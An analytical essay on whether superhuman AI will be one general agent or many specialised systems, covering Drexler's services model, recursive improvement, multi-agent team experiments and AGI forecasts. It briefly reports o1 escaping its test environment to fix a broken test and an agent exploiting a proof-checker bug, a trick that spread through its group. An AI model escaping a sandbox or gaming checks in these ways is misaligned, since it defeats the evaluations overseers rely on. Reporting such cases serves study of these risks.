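Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tools, which answer questions and leave every action to a person. Some people hope to keep AI safe by building only such tools. Branwen's main premise is that all problems are really reinforcement learning problems, in which a system learns from the results of its own choices. An agent can choose what to do in the world, which calculations to run, and what to learn from. Branwen concludes that agents will be more intelligent and efficient than tools, and worth more to their owners.

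A tool that reads medical scans has to give its best guess from the scan it receives. An agent doing the same job could order a blood test to tell two equally likely diagnoses apart, and could spend longer on difficult cases. o3 already chooses its own calculations in a small way when it checks one program against another.

*Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, adds that developers may get agents whether or not they want them, because training AIs to be more effective tends to make them act more like agents. Companies want agents because their customers do. The page cites a case in which OpenAI's o1 got out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

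Developers have largely done what Branwen predicted, and nearly every leading model now works as an agent. Agents built on language models still depend on prediction, because much of what they know comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, which involves no action.

An AI can also be an agent without being general. AlphaGo chose its own moves and learned from the results, but it could only play Go. Branwen's argument is therefore relevant to whether AI will work unaided, but much less to whether one AI will do every task. Agents can do a wider range of tasks when they can use other software, including specialised models, but that software may count as help.

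### The cost of handing work over

People divide work because no one can learn everything, but working together takes meetings and contracts and leads to misunderstandings. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that AI would avoid these problems. People can't copy a skill from one person to another, but an AI that has mastered contract law could pass on the relevant weights. If one system can hold every skill and direct all its parts, it doesn't need prices or contracts, and will outperform any group that does need them.

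In drug development, a toxicology service in case C might report only that a molecule had failed. A single model would also have the reason for the failure and could use it to design the next molecule.

Hanson (2019), in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes several people who made similar arguments against Eric Drexler's comprehensive AI services model. Rohin Shah thought that services would come first, but that a single general agent would outperform them at most tasks once somebody could build one. His reason was that, in experience so far, a system trained on a whole task usually beats one that people assembled from parts. Another critic argued that many complex tasks don't divide neatly, and that it is more efficient to combine services when many of them need the same abilities.

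Hanson answers with the economics of firms. A company tends to make a component itself if the component must fit closely with its main decisions or would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise it buys the component. Marx and Engels expected firms to merge into a few giants, and Hanson thinks people who expect one giant AI are repeating their mistake. His comparison is useful, but in his own theory the choice between making and buying depends on the cost of coordination, and copying skills between machines could change that cost greatly.

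Readers of the forum essay raised a more technical problem. A model needs different background information for each job, such as a company's internal documents or a client's preferences. It can copy this information to another instance, but that instance eventually runs out of room. One commenter wrote that the leading models may be the best at nearly everything, but not all at the same time. The author expects each job to require little information, since people become competent in most jobs within six months to three years. Even so, the total for every job in an economy could be very large.

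Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among cooperating agents is currently often superficial. A developer gives copies of one general model different instructions, and most of the gain comes from working in parallel. Copies of a single model seem to have an advantage in sharing what they learn. This makes case B more likely to beat case C, the market of specialised services. It does not show that either can do every task, because easy cooperation can't supply an ability that none of the copies has.

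### AI that improves AI

The most ambitious argument, from recursive improvement, extends Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. If AI systems keep designing better successors, their research may also close whatever gaps remain in other fields. Superintelligence in every field would then follow soon after AI had automated AI research alone.

Progress could in theory be explosive. Let *R* be the research ability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

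d*R*/d*t* = *kR*<sup>2</sup>,

where *k* is a constant. Each doubling then takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, all the later ones fit into the second year, at the end of which *R* would be infinite. Nothing real grows like this for long. Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and delays to flatten the curve at some point, but say that nobody knows where.

Fast research is only useful in other fields if it can find and close the gaps there. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that an AI inside a data centre could not do so quickly. He reasons as follows:

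1. Most skills take practice.
2. The companies that build AI don't have suitable practice material for most tasks.
3. Learning more from each example won't help, because for most tasks there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't fill the gap.
5. The missing data will therefore come only from using AI throughout the economy.

As evidence that models need practice, Reed cites the company Mechanize, where an engineer may spend a week building a training exercise to correct one failure in a leading model. He admits that his claim about missing data is partly a guess, but it rests on a good distinction between doing a job and describing it. Programmers' work is text, and the internet is full of it. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the job. There is "no Github for closing a Series B", a round of investment in a young company. Claude can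 write well about strategy in the card game Dominion, but Reed says it isn't very good at playing it.

He argues that simulations fail because an AI can't tell whether it is improving at a task it doesn't yet understand, and because some information, such as whether customers will like a new product, doesn't exist until people act. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An isolated AI might raise its test scores every week without getting better at anything outside the laboratory.

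The obvious reply is that AI researchers could invent an AI that learns on the job. Reed doubts that they could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Byrnes has a strong counterexample in the human brain, which evolved to handle the problems of the savannah and later learned to build computers. A learning algorithm can evidently work far outside the conditions that produced it, but the example doesn't show that researchers could recognise such an algorithm in advance.

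AI companies also have contact with the outside world. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a model's conversations with millions or billions of users could supply training data just beyond its current ability. Reed would probably agree, since he objects to the idea of a sudden leap in private and does not think superintelligence is impossible. He suggests that AI companies may take over one industry at a time and learn from running each one, which could still end in one system that does nearly everything.

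To improve a system, developers need a measure of success that is fast, covers general ability and still works when the system is better than any human judge. Nobody knows how to build one. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem, and data from the real world would not solve it. Existing benchmarks quickly stop being useful, and powerful systems tend to find the flaws in any measure used to evaluate them.

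Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment by Paglieri and others in which a group of AI agents proved mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. When the problems became hard, one agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the others. The proof checker failed even though mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check.

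One partial solution is for AI to write new tests as fast as the old ones stop being useful, for example by having one system set problems for another. Another is for developers to judge AI by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, where results are harder to fake but arrive slowly. Either would help most where a correct answer is easy to recognise. Recursive improvement may therefore widen the gap between AI's ability in mathematics or programming and its ability in work such as managing a hospital, where the effects of a bad decision can take years to appear.

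If Byrnes's algorithm exists and AI researchers find it, much of this difficulty would disappear. A system that learned as people do would get its feedback from the job itself, so nobody would need to prepare a test for each task. Without such an algorithm, self-improvement can make AI very good at tasks where its developers can measure performance, but these are far fewer than the tasks people want done.

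## Why might capability stay spread over many systems?

A system that could do every task might still do very little of the work, because people would give most jobs to cheaper systems. Or no such system may appear for a long time, and groups of narrower systems may reach superhuman ability without it. Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services is the most detailed account of how that could happen.

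### Services that make services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from how people develop AI. Researchers pick a problem, decide what kinds of solution to search through, set an objective and train a system until it performs the task. Drexler calls the resulting system a service. Rohin Shah's 2019 summary of Drexler's work, published under the same title, defines a service as an AI system that performs a particular task with limits on its time, its resources and the results it delivers. A superhuman translator would count because its work would end when the text was translated, even though it would need to know a great deal about history and engineering to translate well.

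The range of services then grows in four steps:

1. Researchers build services for separate tasks, some of which are parts of AI research itself.
2. Those services make it faster to build others, so people automate more of the research.
3. Eventually one service can develop new services on request, by training a new system or combining existing ones.
4. Whenever somebody has a task that no service covers, they ask for a new one.

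Suppose a vet wants an AI that can read X-rays of parrots. A development service could collect images, adapt an existing X-ray system, test it and deliver it. The new system would have no knowledge of contract law, and the development service would not need to be able to treat parrots. But the collection of services could now do one more task, and it could keep growing this way until it covered nearly everything. Drexler therefore calls the services "comprehensive" and describes the whole collection as a form of general intelligence.

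Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2019) compares the spread of capability over many AI systems with the history of machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than the body does.

Drexler's model still allows AI to improve AI very quickly. Better services speed up research, and the research produces better services, without any system rewriting itself. Readers have disagreed about how much of this work people would still do. Alexander thought human researchers would still have to combine the insights, and that nobody's first choice would be to automate every part. Shah took Drexler to mean that basic AI research could run without people, fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Shah's reading fits Drexler's abstract better, because the abstract includes AI research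 among the tasks people could automate.

### Rational parts without a single goal

Drexler denies that a collection of AI services that can do everything is simply a general agent with many parts. Economists model a rational agent as maximising a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Each service might fit that model, but a system made of rational agents need not.

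A standard example from voting theory shows why. Three services have to choose between molecules X, Y and Z by majority vote, and each has a perfectly consistent ranking:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | X | Y | Z |
| Manufacturing | Y | Z | X |
| Effectiveness | Z | X | Y |

Suppose a group of three votes on pairs of options, and X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two votes to one. No set of numbers can put X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X, so the group has no utility function even though each member has one.

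The argument proves that a collection of services *need not* behave like one agent, but not that it won't. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) describes how it might come to do so. Companies will want to remove people who slow the services down. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on another AI's way of carrying it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The narrow systems may then merge into one that makes the decisions, perhaps with a goal as open-ended as maximising shareholder value.

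Ngo's other argument concerns the service that combines the others. To assemble the right services for an unfamiliar job, this overseer would need a broad understanding of the world and the ability to monitor long plans, which would make it close to a general agent. Ngo expects Drexler to reply that the overseer could itself consist of bounded services. In that case, they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified one.

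### Tasks that are hard to divide

Ngo agrees that services will probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single superhuman AGI. He doubts that services will keep their lead, because many complex tasks don't split into separate parts. For example, while commenting on Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind, and he revised it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the comments.

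He objects to AI modules whose roles people have to specify, or even understand, but not to modules in general. He thinks a system that learns its own internal divisions will probably do better. He also thinks services that need the same mental faculties would be more efficient as one system, especially if it could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do.

Alexander raises the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense, which seems to come from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler accepts that some services will need broad knowledge and the ability to learn as they go, but says that they would still be services. In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai gives the example of a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be, which would have little data to train on.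 If developers used a general reasoner instead, it could replace many of the narrow services too. Shah was asked how anyone would build the prediction service and replied that he couldn't really explain it.

This seems to me the weakest part of Drexler's model.

A service that could learn on the job and had enough common sense to plan for a nuclear crisis would be narrow only in that its owner used it for one purpose.

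Language models have since made it more important to distinguish a system from its use. Drexler later wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but one general technology now translates, summarises, writes code and answers medical questions. He granted that this significantly weakens, but does not settle, his argument that a general agent would be more complex to build than a set of services. He still thinks his model describes AI well, because developers adapt general models to particular tasks with further training or instructions, and he thinks their generality makes them easier to specialise.

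Under that defence, there are still many services, but they are much less separate. If a thousand services all run on the same weights, they are more like case B, the million copies of one model, than case C, the market of specialised services.

### Limited capacity and conflicting tasks

Goldfeder and colleagues argue for systems that differ in their weights as well as their instructions. One reason they give is "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a model worse at another. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each example, and two tasks can push the same weight in opposite directions.

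In the simplest case, a model has one weight, and its best value is 2 for one task and 6 for another. The error on each task is the square of the weight's distance from that task's best value. Training equally on both tasks sets the weight to 4, which gives an error of 4 on each. Two separate models, one for each task, would have no error.

A second weight would also solve the problem, if the model could tell which task it was doing. Many large models work roughly like this, sending each input to a specialised subset of their weights. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that uniform, shared weights are not the best way to achieve breadth. But a model with specialised parts could still be case A, the single model that outdoes every expert, so negative transfer is an argument for separate systems only when capacity is scarce.

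They accept the "bitter lesson" that computing power tends to beat human expertise, but distinguish how much developers know about a subject from how narrowly a system focuses on it. As computers improve, developers may need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system may still do better if it works only on proteins. The distinction is fair, but general models mostly did better than specialised ones in the 2026 comparisons. AlphaFold, the main example they give for specialisation, dates from a time when no general model could attempt the task.

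Their comparison with markets is more persuasive. Customers neglect a model that costs too much for the job, however capable it is.

### A better translator that gets little of the work

Suppose a general model translates better than a small model built only for translation, but costs a hundred times as much per page. The small translator charges 1 cent a page and makes a serious error on 4% of pages. The general model charges $1 and makes one on 1% of pages. The full cost of a page is then

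price + (chance of a serious error × cost of the error).

| Cost of a serious error | Full cost per page, small translator | Full cost per page, general model |
|---|---|---|
| $5, as in a product review | $0.21 | $1.05 |
| $33 | $1.33 | $1.33 |
| $1,000, as in a leaflet for a medicine | $40.01 | $11.00 |

An online shop with a million reviews to translate would spend about $210,000 with the small translator and $1.05 million with the general model, so it would choose the small translator even though its translations are worse. A drug company would choose the general model for its leaflets. There are far more reviews, messages and menus than medicine leaflets, so the small translator would translate most of the pages.

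A system that could do every task therefore won't necessarily do them all. Most definitions of superintelligence concern what a system could do, but forecasts about jobs, or about which companies will control the work, also depend on what people will pay it to do. The general model in the example could meet a strict definition while translating one page in a thousand. It might even send routine pages to the small translator, though it could translate them itself.

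An office might instead use one general model for everything, even if a specialized model would do each job slightly better, because it doesn't want to choose, test and pay for twenty services.

Falling prices favour the general model. Genewein and colleagues estimate, conservatively, that better hardware and algorithms cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, both prices in the example would fall by a factor of 64 in three years. The general model would still cost a hundred times as much as the translator, but the difference would be only about 1.5 cents a page. It would then be the better choice whenever a serious error cost more than about 50 cents, instead of $33. This assumes the office keeps using the same two models. If people always want the newest general model, and each new one needs more computing power, the price gap could persist.

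### Patchworks and group agents

Cost explains why many systems might remain in use alongside a general one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., 2025) sets out the patchwork hypothesis, that general ability may appear in a group of agents before any single system has it. The agents would have complementary skills and tools, and would pass work to one another. The paper uses the idea mainly to argue for safeguards that cover groups as well as individual systems.

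An investor deciding whether to buy a copper mine in Chile might use four AI agents: one to read the company's filings in Spanish, one to interpret satellite pictures of the site, one to model the price of copper and one to check the mining permits. Together they can answer a question that none of them could answer alone. If the group lacked only the agent that checks permits, it could become able to do the whole job as soon as somebody connected that agent. General ability might then arrive without any company releasing a new model, and people might not notice for some time.

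Genewein and colleagues describe a similar route from AGI to superintelligence. Agents that are each about as capable as a person could form a "group agent", a term from philosophy for a group with beliefs and aims that may differ from those of its members. Their example is a fully automated corporation. Such a group could be more capable than any of its members, just as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could.

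Such a group could organise itself as a market, in which agents bid for work and prices determine who does what. It could also be run centrally. Human managers can talk to only a few people at a time, so large organisations need many layers of them. But an AI chief executive might in effect talk to every employee at once. Genewein and colleagues expect different arrangements to suit different situations.

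One view is that human groups gain mainly from working in parallel and from diversity, because specialists can do together what a uniform group could not. Copies of one model can work in parallel, but it is an open research question whether they can also gain from teamwork as diverse specialists do.

Capability might stay spread over many systems partly because copies of one system can share mistakes. If five advisers are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Copies of a model fall somewhere in between, because they have the same weights, but their answers are partly random and their operator can give them different information.

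If specialisation turns out to help, its effects could build up. Genewein and colleagues point out that Einstein could not have developed general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for his food, even with every physics book available. Similarly, a group of agents that saved computing power by specialising could use it to run more agents, which would allow further specialisation. The researchers don't know whether this will matter much for AI.

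### Experiments with teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested teams of up to four agents against single agents. The revised version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same tools, the same instructions and the same total limit on reasoning steps.

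The teams took four forms. In an independent team, agents worked separately, and software joined their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a lead agent divided the task and checked the results. In a decentralised team, all the agents discussed the task with each other. A hybrid team had both a lead agent and some discussion between the others.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
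|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

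On average, teams of agents did 0.3% worse than single agents, but results varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulation and news while a second read company filings and a third examined the effects on the business. A single agent doing the same work searched the sources one at a time and covered less.

The Minecraft tasks had no parts that agents could usefully work on separately. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took an instant and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did anything necessary, and the messages between the agents used up steps they needed for planning.

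Kim and colleagues report that adding agents tends to reduce performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results include exceptions. For example, a decentralised team improved on a single agent that already did 62.9% of the office work. Their statistical model predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations not used to fit it, but explained only about 37% of the variation in success rates. The two computing benchmarks used 20 problems for each combination, so small differences there may be due to chance.

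Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the share of tasks failed, which was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for teams as for single agents.

### Teams with no more computing power than one agent

A team and a single agent can take the same number of steps but use different amounts of computing. Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. A team may therefore perform better simply because it uses more computing.

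*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams of agents given the same budget of thinking tokens. It tested five kinds of team, using models from three families, on questions that required linking several facts, such as which river runs through the birthplace of a certain museum's architect. Except at the smallest budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, debating teams 38.0% and teams working in sequence 37.6%. With only 100, debating teams averaged 37.0% and single agents 29.0%, but the models hardly reasoned at all at that budget.

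Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem about information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages drawn from a text can't contain more evidence about the answer than the text did. An agent with the full text could also write the same messages for itself, so in principle it can always do at least as well.

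The theorem assumes that the agent uses everything it reads. Real models overlook details in long or cluttered documents, so a second agent that picks out the relevant page might help. Tran and Kiela predict that teams of agents will catch up with single agents in such cases. This matters for large projects, whose records may be much too long for one agent to read.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine earlier studies and finds that many apparent gains from using a team of agents come from extra attempts. A single agent can also make extra attempts by answering a question several times and choosing its most common answer. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team had beaten a single answer, the team showed no gain over repeated answers.

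In a study by Choi and colleagues, one of the nine, debate among five agents gave worse results than a simple vote on the answers they had before debating. Across 14 pairings of models and benchmarks, the vote was right 74.7% of the time, the debate 71.5%, and a single answer 67.0%.

The vote also cost much less. For *K* agents that debate for *T* rounds and read each other's latest messages, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates that the same tokens would buy

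*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

separate answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the combined length of the question and answer. If the two are equally long, a two-round debate among five agents costs as much as 20 separate answers.

Debate can make agents less accurate because they persuade each other of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If 80% start out right, 4% of all agents switch to the right answer in the first round and 8% switch to a wrong one, leaving 76% right. At these rates, debate improves accuracy only if fewer than two-thirds of the agents start out right. This may partly explain why Kim and colleagues found smaller gains where single agents were already good. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that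 agents switch at the same rate however many others disagree with them.

Teams have more to gain when each member has different evidence. In an extreme case, three agents each see one random digit, 0 or 1, and have to say whether the sum is odd. They need all three digits, because odd and even are equally likely given any two. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested an open-weight model on a less extreme task in which agents had to pool their evidence. The agents did better than a vote that had a smaller budget, but worse than a placebo version with mismatched messages and worse than random guessing among the four options. They had the evidence between them, but they also needed to share it and interpret it correctly.

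Most of these teams consisted of copies of one model, so the results are more relevant to case B than to case C. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which studies teams of different sizes in software development, notes that earlier work blamed the limits of larger teams on redundant output, too little diversity and rising coordination overhead. Specialised services from different firms might avoid the redundancy, but coordinating them would probably be harder.

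People often use teams to save time, so an equal budget is also not always the right comparison. The thousand agents that reproduced the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem finished in little more than a day. If nine-tenths of their effort had been wasted, they would still have worked as fast as a hundred perfectly efficient agents. A company with a deadline might gladly pay for that waste if the job can be split into parts that agents can do at the same time. Where each step depends on the one before, as in the Minecraft tasks, extra agents don't save time either.

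## When do forecasters expect such a system?

Published forecasts for AI that can do everything people do range from 2028 to 2116. Part of that spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from wording, because the forecasters are predicting different events. Several of those events could happen without any one system that can do everything.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply. They told both groups to ignore jobs that require a human,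 such as jury service, and to consider what was feasible, not what people would adopt.

| Event | 10% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2023 survey | 50% chance, 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Full automation of labor | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The researchers put full automation 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence. It should come no later, because jobs consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap in 2016, when researchers put full automation 122 years away, in about 2138, and high-level machine intelligence in 2061.

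Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents to the question about jobs first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have considered physical work only when they read the word "occupation", or imagined businesses actually replacing their staff.

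The forecasts also depended on how researchers were asked to answer. Those asked to name the year when high-level machine intelligence would be 50% likely put it 17 years away, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, which separately would have given dates of about 2040 and 2057.

AI has since reached some of these milestones earlier than forecast. The researchers gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. AI solved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, three years later, although a mathematician steered the work. Genewein and colleagues also list an AI-built proof about the forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which are the subject of another Millennium problem.

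Neither question requires one system to do every task. "Machines" could mean a different machine for each task, so case C, the market of specialised services, would satisfy both.

### An expert panel in 2026

A more recent survey does ask about a single system. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a round held in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

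- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

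The experts' 2050 date applies only if AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the two figures gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. If that chance rose steadily between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in about 2057. A footnote to the same post describes the event as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a harder test than beating the 90th percentile.

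The panel's vote also complicates the question, because a forecaster might be sure that AGI will exist in 2035 and still expect most panellists to deny it until 2045. The institute had to revise its earlier announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers criticised how it had reported another question that depended on the panel's future opinions.

The experts' shorter-term forecasts may underestimate the pace of progress. They predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the round closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos.

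### From automated coder to superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives at the end of 2027. The group also forecasts a series of milestones. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes one of them, the "automated coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. This milestone doesn't require a single system to do all the work, and the AI could still depend on managers to tell it what to build.

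The next milestone is "top-expert-dominating AI", an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence must be much better than the best humans. Lifland says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the AI's lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median human. If the median person scored 50 on some test and the best person 80, a superintelligence would need 140. Many subjects have no scale for measuring such a lead. Both milestones describe a single AI.

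In August, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added a way to date the automated coder from the speed-up that AI gives programmers. If *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at which the milestone arrives and *d* is the time in which (*u* − 1) doubles, the wait is

*d* × log<sub>2</sub>[(*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)].

Kokotajlo estimates a speed-up of 2 today, a speed-up of 20 at the milestone, and a doubling time of five months. The table shows how far the date moves when one input changes.

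| Speed-up today | Doubling time | Wait | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 44 months | Spring 2030 |

The two lowest speed-ups are the ends of a range that METR measured. METR thought this range was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's employees, who may overestimate how much AI helps.

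Two other methods, which extrapolate task length and company revenue, gave similar dates. The three methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for all of them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that a large speed-up for human programmers is poor evidence that AI can work without them. The reply was that AI will take over a growing share of the work until it does all of it. This is plausible for coding, but a small share of the work could still need humans for years.

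The project's full model is also sensitive to its inputs. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of the full model's 33 inputs, which governs how quickly task length grows, could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The simpler model has eight inputs.

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) shows Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI moving later, from 2027 to December 2030. By August 2026 it had moved earlier, to November 2028, according to a reader's comment under that month's update. The project estimates that events are moving 70–90% as fast as in its AI 2027 scenario.

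### Why the dates don't add up

Lifland told AXRP that his median dates were 2032 for the automated coder, 2035 for top-expert-dominating AI and 2036 for superintelligence. The interview came out in August, but 2032 was his view before the April update, so the other two dates are probably outdated too. His median for the time between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI is about 1.25 years, even though his median dates for them are three years apart.

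Suppose, for example, that an automated coder is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2040. Expert-level AI follows one year later with a probability of two-thirds, or ten years later with a probability of one-third. The median date for the coder is 2030 and the median wait is one year, but the median date for expert-level AI is 2038 because long delays at either stage push the combined date back. Subtracting one median date from the other gives eight years, which exaggerates the usual wait.

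The same caution applies to Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, casens (2021) asks how long after a weak AGI "the first superintelligent AI" will arrive. In late October 2025, the estimate was 32.6 months. The estimate for a similar question about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions, was 22.4 months. Forecasters at that time expected a weak AGI in September 2027. Adding 32.6 months gives mid-2030, but that is not the site's median date for superintelligence. In September 2026, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog gave Metaculus's AGI date as February 2033, without naming the question.

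| Event | Forecast | Does it require one system? |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (AI researchers, 2023) | No |
| Machines could do every occupation | 2116 (AI researchers, 2023) | No |
| Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 (experts, 2026) | Yes, though it could contain several models |
| Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland), April 2026 | No |
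| Top-expert-dominating AI | November 2028 (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | Yes |
| Superintelligence | 2036 (Lifland, before April 2026) | Yes |
| First superintelligent AI after a weak AGI | 32.6 months later (Metaculus, October 2025) | Yes, by its wording |

### Ten billion times more computing

The case for early dates relies heavily on growth in effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues put at about tenfold a year, or ten-billion-fold in a decade. That figure combines yearly gains of 1.5-fold from better hardware, 2.5-fold from higher spending and threefold from better algorithms. The hardware trend has lasted six decades and the spending trend about one decade. A newer estimate puts algorithmic progress at sixfold a year, so the total could be higher.

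Epoch AI's latest figures are mixed. In October 2026 it estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. The comparable figure from Genewein and colleagues is 3.75-fold (1.5 × 2.5). But in November Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. It expects that pace to slow.

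| Assumption | Growth in a year | Growth in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | 10 billion times |
| Chip sales grow as Epoch AI estimates, algorithms improve threefold | 7.5 times | 560 million times |
| Spending stops growing | 4 times, rounded down | 1 million times |
| Only hardware improves | 1.5 times | 58 times |

Small differences in the yearly rate compound into enormous ones over a decade, so "ten billion" is best read as an illustration. Even a millionfold change would transform what people could afford. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if costs fell fourfold each year, AI work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

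### More copies before a better model

Extra computing power is more certain to provide more copies of a model than a better model. An operator with ten times as much can run ten times as many copies of the same model. In its August update, the AI Futures Project assumes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds a fixed number of points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. On that assumption, an operator with a thousand times as much compute could either run a thousand times as many copies or train a model that scores higher by three times that number of points.

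Once developers have an expert-level model, they could therefore assemble case B, the million coordinated copies, without any further discovery about intelligence. Case A, the single model that outdoes every expert, would need at least one more advance, and nobody knows how many index points separate the two. The milestones come in the same order, since a model that just reaches the level of top experts could supply the copies for case B, while superintelligence corresponds to case A.

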